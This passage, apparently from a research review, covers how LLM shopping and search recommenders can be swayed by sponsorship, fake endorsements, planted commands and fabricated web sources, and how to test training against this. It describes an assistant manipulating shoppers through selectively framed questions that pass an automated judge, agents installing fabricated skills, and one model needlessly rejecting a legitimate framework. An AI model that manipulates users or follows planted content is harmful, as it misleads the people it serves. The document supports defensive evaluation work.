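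Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups, so a reward based on kept purchases would not have penalised the persuasion. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. If customers were told about sponsorship before being asked whether they were satisfied, their answers would have revealed a small negative effect.

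The persuasion may have done these readers little harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the others on average, and many people would enjoy any of several books. An advertiser with an inferior coat has more reason to pay for persuasion, and its customers have more to lose. But whether they keep the coat would still be a poor measure of harm if the recommender has also persuaded them that it is good.

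### Influence through questions

At launch, OpenAI called the results of its shopping research "organic" and said it never shared users' chats with retailers. ChatGPT now also has a growing advertising business. OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users talk to a business's own agent after clicking an ad, in *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026). Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs auctions and serves the sponsored placements. None of this shows that payments affect the organic recommendations.

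Keeping payments out of the ranking may still not be enough, because an assistant also chooses what to ask. Li (2026) showed this with simulated shoppers in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. In one example, headphones A are better on one feature, the sponsored headphones B are more comfortable, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?", which leaves out the feature on which A is better.

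| | Shopper 1 | Shopper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A's best feature | 68% | 22% |
| Weight on comfort | 22% | 68% |
| Weight on battery life | 10% | 10% |
| Honest answer | Comfort | Comfort |
| Value of A | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Value of B | 0.525 | 0.801 |

Both shoppers truthfully say "comfort", so the recommender picks B for both. This is right for shopper 2 but wrong for shopper 1, whose main concern never comes up. The recommender has no information about who the sponsor is, and its picks follow all the evidence it has.

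Li tested 40 such cases. The recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after questions designed to leave out the rival's strength. The designed questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none, and lowered the average value by 0.055 on a scale where the best products score around 0.8. A milder instruction, saying only that the platform benefits from the sponsored product, changed no picks. The products, preferences and values are invented, so the experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible but not how common it is.

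The manipulation would get past a reward like the one in *Loyal Agents*, which checks a decision against the available evidence. Li had another language model judge 20 of the recommendations that followed designed questions. The judge rated all 20 as consistent with the visible evidence, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best option. It marked all 20 as failing when asked whether the questions covered the important trade-off.

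To train against this, a developer could give simulated shoppers hidden preferences, as Li did, and reward the assistant for how well its final pick satisfies them. This would train the assistant's questions as well as its recommendation. The developer could also switch which product is sponsored and penalise any change in the questions or the pick. Requiring the same behaviour in both versions is safe here because a payment to the platform is not evidence of which headphones suit the shopper.

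## What would show that the training generalises

Most of the training experiments tested a model on cases much like those it had learned from. A shop's listings keep changing, and a recommender that resists the mountaineer's praise of coat B this winter will soon meet other products, other kinds of praise and sellers who have noticed what works. *Transfer* means that an effect of training carries over to conditions that were absent from the training data. For a recommender, there are eight kinds:

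- New items: the same sentence of praise appears on coats that the model has not seen.
- New cue types: a sales count or a magazine's award takes the place of the mountaineer.
- New cue positions: the praise moves from the start of the prompt to the end, or into the middle of a description.
- New domains: the model chooses papers or job candidates instead of coats.
- New task formats: it ranks fifty options, or gives advice over several turns, instead of naming one of two.
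- Naturally occurring cues: the praise comes from real sellers and reviewers instead of an experimenter.
- Later fine-tuning: the resistance survives further training for some other purpose.
- Adapting sellers: someone watches what the recommender picks and rewrites a listing until it wins.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, depending on what it learned in training. Suppose that in the training data the words "Recommended by" always introduce praise for a worse coat. A model that learns to ignore any sentence with those words will do well on new coats but fail when a seller writes "The climber's choice" instead. A model that learns to reject whichever coat someone praises will handle new wording and new positions, but it will also reject the best coat when a careful reviewer praises it.

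In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of consistency-training methods, BCT made Llama less likely to follow the cue it was trained to resist, but more likely to follow persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

Results can differ even between two sets of new questions. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, another version of the paper on EIT, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained their models on maths, physics, law and chemistry questions. They then tested the models on 246 new questions from the same subjects and 432 from biology, computer science, economics and health. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy before and after training.

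| Test | Training subjects | Held-out subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 66.2% → 80.8% | 77.0% → 84.4% |
| Misleading popularity claim | 63.3% → 68.7% | 70.1% → 83.3% |
| Correct answer listed second | 41.0% → 63.0% | 47.7% → 40.9% |

The loss from a misleading claim shrank from 6.9 points to 1.1 on the held-out subjects but grew from 2.9 points to 12.1 on the subjects the model had trained on. One would expect the reverse, and with so few questions, chance may explain much of the difference. Position bias looks much better after training in the first column and slightly worse in the second, where the figure probably rests on 44 questions. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

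### What the training studies held out

The next table shows what the main tests in four training studies held out from training. The studies are Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning on 50 hiring examples, the comparison of four consistency-training methods, EIT, and Huang and colleagues' manipulation cases. A dash marks a kind of transfer that the main tests did not cover.

| Kind of transfer | Hiring examples | Consistency training | EIT | Manipulation cases |
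|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items | 150 candidate pools | 465 questions | 432 questions | A random share of the cases |
| New cue types | – | Five | Endorsements, irrelevant remarks, list position | – |
| New cue positions | – | Three | Only together with a new cue type | – |
| New domains | – | – | Four exam subjects, two other question sets | – |
| New task formats | – | – | – | – |
| Naturally occurring cues | – | – | – | – |
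| Later fine-tuning | – | 125 steps | – | – |
| Adapting sellers | – | – | – | – |

No published study appears to have trained a model in one recommendation domain and tested it in another. EIT comes closest, but it moves between exam subjects. The topic changes, say from physics to biology, but each question still has one right answer and one wrong one. Moving from job candidates to coats would also change what counts as quality, which cues appear and how much the listing leaves out.

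The two studies with the widest range of consumer and hiring decisions held out the least from training, but both teams already have the data for a harder test. BiasRecBench contains 200 items in each of three domains, so Tang and colleagues could train on recruitment and test on shopping. Huang and colleagues' manipulation cases cover financial advice, shopping and general information, and their 75 types of manipulation fall into nine classes. They could divide the same cases differently, training on two domains or eight classes and testing on the one left out.

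Huang and colleagues tested their trained 4B model on data other than their own. It beat an 8B model from earlier work on a benchmark about keeping a user's secrets. Its scores did not fall on four tests of maths and narrative reasoning, so training did no obvious damage to those skills. None of these tests measured whether the model would resist a fake endorsement in a domain it had not trained on.

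Yang and Yeung trained a model on source reliability, then tested it on reliability figures and formats that it hadn't seen in training. It did much worse on new values, and worse still when the prompt gave a count of cases instead of a percentage. A new way of stating the same fact can therefore be as hard for a model as a new subject.

Because "held-out" can mean new questions or new cue types, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to state which they mean. Researchers who study recommenders should also state whether the domain was new.

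### How much an average can hide

Even a test in the right domain needs to report results by topic, because the bias can vary widely within a domain. In the audit of paper recommendations by Jinadu and colleagues, swapping credentials changed 39.2% of picks overall, but the rate ranged from 15.7% to 57.8% across 25 computer science topics.

| Topic | Changed after swapping | Changed after boosting |
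|---|---|---|
| Text summarisation | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Fairness in machine learning | 49.4% | 25.4% |
| Machine translation | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| Generative adversarial networks | 28.4% | 29.8% |
| Alignment of language models | 27.3% | 21.9% |
| Attention mechanisms | 15.7% | 13.9% |

If training halved the rate in 24 topics but did nothing for text summarisation, the average would fall from 39.2% to about 20.8%. That would look like a success, but someone searching for papers on summarisation would be no better off. The topics also don't follow a single order of difficulty. The topic of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, has one of the lowest rates after swapping and the second highest after boosting.

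Some of this spread is chance. Each topic has only ten research questions. With eight models and three instructions, that makes 240 comparisons, but all 24 comparisons for one question share the same ten papers and so tend to change together. Jinadu and colleagues measured how far pairs of models agree on which picks change, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.143. If that is roughly the correlation $\rho$ among the $m=24$ comparisons for a question, the 240 comparisons carry about as much information as

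$$\frac{240}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{240}{1+23\times0.143}\approx56$$

independent ones. The 95% margin for one topic is then about 13 points, so topics with the same underlying rate would mostly fall between 26% and 52%. Text summarisation lies somewhat above that range and attention mechanisms well below it. Topics therefore probably do differ, although the true correlation may be higher, since the same model answers each question under three instructions.

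The audit can't show why the rates differ, because it has no independent measure of how well each paper fits its question. The questions about attention mechanisms may each have had one paper that was plainly the best match, so credentials had little effect on the choice. In that case the low rate would reflect a wide quality gap and wouldn't measure resistance. Jinadu and colleagues also expect credentials to carry different weight in medicine and the social sciences.

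Averages over cue positions can mislead in the same way. In Gupta and colleagues' main test, ACT and AttCT removed roughly half of the trained cue's harmful influence, but only a third of the test items had the cue at the start of the prompt, as in training. On those items, every method removed at least 80% of the influence. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed 14% to 28%.

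### Inserted sentences and real web pages

Experimenters wrote nearly all the cues in these studies. Some cues in BiasRecBench, such as a pledge to save polar bears, are unlike anything in an ordinary listing, and Wang and colleagues list their use of stock phrases as a limitation of EIT. Real promotional pages are many paragraphs long, match the pages around them and often agree with one another.

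Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, came closer to those conditions. They tested 13 models as search agents, programs that search the web, read the results and recommend something. The 44 questions were about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced one to three of the ten real search results with invented ones that promoted a chosen product or service. A language model wrote the replacements to match the quality of the top real results, and human reviewers then checked all 264 files and removed telltale signs.

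The table shows how often the agents recommended the promoted product, averaged over the 13 models.

| Kind of manipulation | Promoted product recommended |
|---|---|
| Commands that software reads but people don't see | 0.3% |
| Claims that software reads but people don't see | 2.4% |
| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One official-looking source | 14.2% |
| Several apparently independent sources | 24.8% |
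| Sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

Almost every model would have passed a safety test limited to the first three kinds. Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, none exceeded 4.5% on any of them. The last two kinds replaced three results instead of one, so they differ from the others in quantity as well as realism. However, repeating the same source didn't help the attacker, while adding a distinct source did.

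Short inserted sentences can still be strong cues. A single line about the authors lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 38 points in BiasRecBench, where the options were close enough in quality for the line to decide between them. The invented web pages also made claims about the product, so an agent that recommended it may have believed false facts rather than deferred to a title. Training against one-line endorsements might help little with pages of that kind, and nobody has tried it.

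One possible flaw is that GPT-5.4-mini wrote the invented pages and was also one of the models tested. It recommended the promoted product in only 0.8% of cases, perhaps because it recognised its own style. A repeat of the test with text that Claude had rewritten gave a similar pattern across models, which makes that explanation less likely.

The study also comes closest to testing transfer between domains, although none of the models had, as far as is publicly known, gone through one of the training methods above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a promoted product in the four main domains, and GPT-5.4-mini almost never did. Chen and colleagues then tested a fifth domain, add-on skills for AI agents, where a recommendation becomes a command to install software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate agent framework, in eight of ten cases without any manipulation. GPT-5.4-mini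 and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases. Two models that had looked almost equally reliable therefore failed in opposite directions once the domain changed, and the difference between them was large, though the samples were small.

A true rate above zero can still produce a score of zero. With no successes in 264 cases, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1.1%. If the six versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, it is better to count the 44 questions than the 264 cases, which raises the limit to nearly 7%.

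Sellers in the real world have already begun to adapt. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) describes AI assistants accidentally steering shoppers towards online shops that scammers had created with AI. In such a case the whole shop is the cue, so a filter cannot remove it by deleting a single sentence.

### Do newer models improve without special training?

If each new generation of models resists these cues better than the last, a developer might do just as well by waiting for newer models. Developers could also easily credit a training method with progress that would have happened without it.

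A November 2026 test gives some support to this view. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reported on nine models that went Christmas shopping 6,156 times in total. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If the runs were evenly divided, each model had 684, so Claude Opus's true rate would be below about 0.5% and the other eight models would average about 42%.

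So at least one model avoids this trap reliably, but the test gives no reason to think a model is safe just because it is in use in late 2026. The headline result could also reflect a general distrust of discounts rather than good judgement. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering the same product at a fake discount and at a real one, and checking whether the model takes only the real one.

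BiasRecBench lets readers compare two generations of models from one company. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when Tang and colleagues added a cue to a worse option.

| Cue and domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Planted command, papers | −10.5 | −14.0 |
| Planted command, shopping | −46.0 | +4.5 |
| Planted command, recruitment | −39.0 | +27.0 |
| Authority, papers | −32.5 | −38.0 |
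| Authority, shopping | −10.0 | −9.0 |
| Authority, recruitment | −20.5 | −42.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, resisted planted commands far better than the older one in two domains. In recruitment, the command changed 29% of its picks and raised accuracy by 27 points, so almost every change was a correction. The model apparently treated the command as evidence against the candidate, as the models fine-tuned on hiring examples also seem to have done. It did worse than the older model against endorsements on papers and in recruitment, and about the same in shopping. Better resistance to one kind of cue did not bring better resistance to another, even in the same model and on the same benchmark.

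Accuracy alone can also make a newer model look more resistant than it is, because better judgement hides a bias in the same way as a wide quality gap. Suppose a recommender chooses between two coats, where $d$ is the lead it perceives for the better coat and $c$ is the push that praise gives to the worse one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{better coat})=\sigma(d-c),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An older model with $d=1$ and $c=1$ picks the better coat 73% of the time without the praise and 50% with it. A newer model with $d=4$ and the same $c$ picks it 98% of the time without the praise and 95% with it. The loss has shrunk from 23 points to 3, even though the praise pushes both models equally hard. It will return to 23 points if the newer model has to choose between two coats that it finds hard to separate.

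Comparing odds removes this effect. In the two-coat model, praise divides the odds of a correct pick by $e^c$, however large $d$ is. The calculation is only approximate with more than two options, but it can be applied to the authority results in BiasRecBench.

| Domain | Odds divided by, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Odds divided by, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Shopping | 2.0 | 2.6 |
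| Recruitment | 2.3 | 7.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro found the best option more often when there was no cue, but endorsements shifted its odds more in all three domains, even in shopping, where its accuracy fell slightly less. With 200 items per test, only the difference in recruitment is too large to explain by chance, and differences between the clean pools may have contributed. Still, these results don't suggest that better judgement brought more resistance to authority.

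Other results on recent models are mixed. In the search-agent tests, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 31.4% of cases and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash in 25.8%. Most of that improvement came from cases with apparently independent sources. The newer model's rate was higher when the sources cited one another (75.0% against 65.9%), though the difference was only four questions. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 changed financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and urgency, even though its input included the user's need for ready cash.

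It is hard to establish that any commercial model has had no special training against these biases. As Jinadu and colleagues note, the companies don't publish what goes into their later training, and some of them may already train against endorsements or planted commands. Comparing an old model with a new one therefore can't show whether such training works. To test that, a developer has to train copies of one model with and without the remedy and compare them on the same items. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, and also found that the trained model resisted misleading popularity claims better than larger Qwen models without the remedy. The experiment would be worth repeating with a model from late 2026.

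### A test that could settle the question

BiasRecBench's three domains would make a good start. A developer would train on two, test on the third, and rotate until each has been held out. A fourth domain, such as hotels, would stay untouched until the end, because developers who see poor results on a held-out domain will adjust their settings and try again. After a few rounds of this, results on that domain no longer show how well the training generalises to a new one.

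Each test item would come in matched versions. For example, a model might have to choose between two coats whose listings omit how well they keep out rain. In one version, no source comments on either coat. In another, a source with a poor record favours the worse coat. In a third, a source whose good record the shop has verified favours the better one. Mountaineers and laboratories should both appear with good and bad records. Otherwise a model could pass by trusting laboratories and ignoring mountaineers, whatever their records. Some sources with poor records should also favour the better coat, so that a model gains nothing by always opposing them.

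These invented results show how the three versions separate outcomes that a single accuracy would confuse.

| Model | No cue | Misleading cue | Informative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Trained, ignores every source | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Trained, compares coats better | 85% | 75% | 93% |
| Trained, selective | 70% | 68% | 84% |

All three trained models do better than the untrained one when a cue is misleading. The first does so by ignoring its sources, so it no longer learns anything from good ones. The second has the highest accuracy in every column, and a shop might reasonably choose it, but cues shift its odds just as much as they did before training. Only the third has learned to tell good sources from misleading ones. Gupta and colleagues' criterion that informative cues lose at most half as much influence as misleading ones could also be used here.

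Tang and colleagues limited their pools to about five options to control the quality gap, and they plan to use larger ones. A shop's search may return dozens of products, so the test should include pools of fifty or more, with the cue attached to each option equally often. It should also vary the quality gap, from a near tie to a lead of several criteria. If the trained model beats the untrained one when the gap is wide but only matches it when the gap is narrow, training has probably improved its comparisons without reducing the bias.

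The experimenter should run every unchanged prompt several times to measure how often the pick changes on its own. The experimenter should also read the pick from the complete answer, because Gupta and colleagues found that, for up to a fifth of prompts, a model's first word or symbol implied a different answer from the one it went on to write.

A second technical problem could easily spoil a comparison. Developers often train a small set of additional weights and later merge them into the original model, which involves rounding. In 48 of 51 trained models, merging changed the results by more than the tolerance the researchers had set in advance. A shop should therefore test the exact version it intends to deploy.

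After the first round of tests, the developer would fine-tune every copy on ordinary material unrelated to cues and test again. This must include the untrained copy, because ordinary fine-tuning alone can make a model follow cues more. Gupta and colleagues know of only one earlier test of whether consistency-style training lasts, and it concerned training against deception.

The last test would use sellers who adapt. A separate team would play the seller of a worse coat, see which coat the recommender picks, and revise its listing over a fixed number of rounds, within rules about what it may change. The result would be a curve showing how often the worse coat wins after each round. None of the training studies includes a test like this. Huang and colleagues used a fixed opponent in their secrecy training and prepared the manipulative cards in advance. Hou and colleagues' results with a review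 filter hint at what to expect, since praise written with knowledge of the filter raised a product's rank more than twice as far as ordinary praise did.

Three more copies of the model would help researchers interpret the results: one given only a warning in the prompt, one trained on clean pools to isolate the effect of practice, and one trained on imitation examples. Researchers should also write down their predictions before each step, as Gupta and colleagues did, because any of these results would be easy to explain after the fact.

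### How many items the test needs

Suppose that a trained recommender changes its pick on 20% of the test items. The 95% margin of error for 200 items and for 2,000 items is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}\approx0.055\qquad\text{and}\qquad1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{2000}}\approx0.018$$

With 200 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%. With 2,000, it lies between about 18.2% and 21.8%.

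Comparing two models takes more items than measuring one. If training lowers the flip rate from 20% to 15%, and each model answers a separate set of 200 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.4 points, so the improvement could be chance. About 900 items per model would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. Using the same items for both models usually reduces the number needed.

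These numbers apply to each domain separately, and to each topic if the developer wants results by topic. Two thousand papers-and-questions items spread over 25 topics leave 80 per topic, with a margin of almost 9 points. Running one item ten times doesn't count as ten items, because it shows only how consistent the model is on that item. The developer needs new items to learn how the model will treat items it hasn't been tested on.
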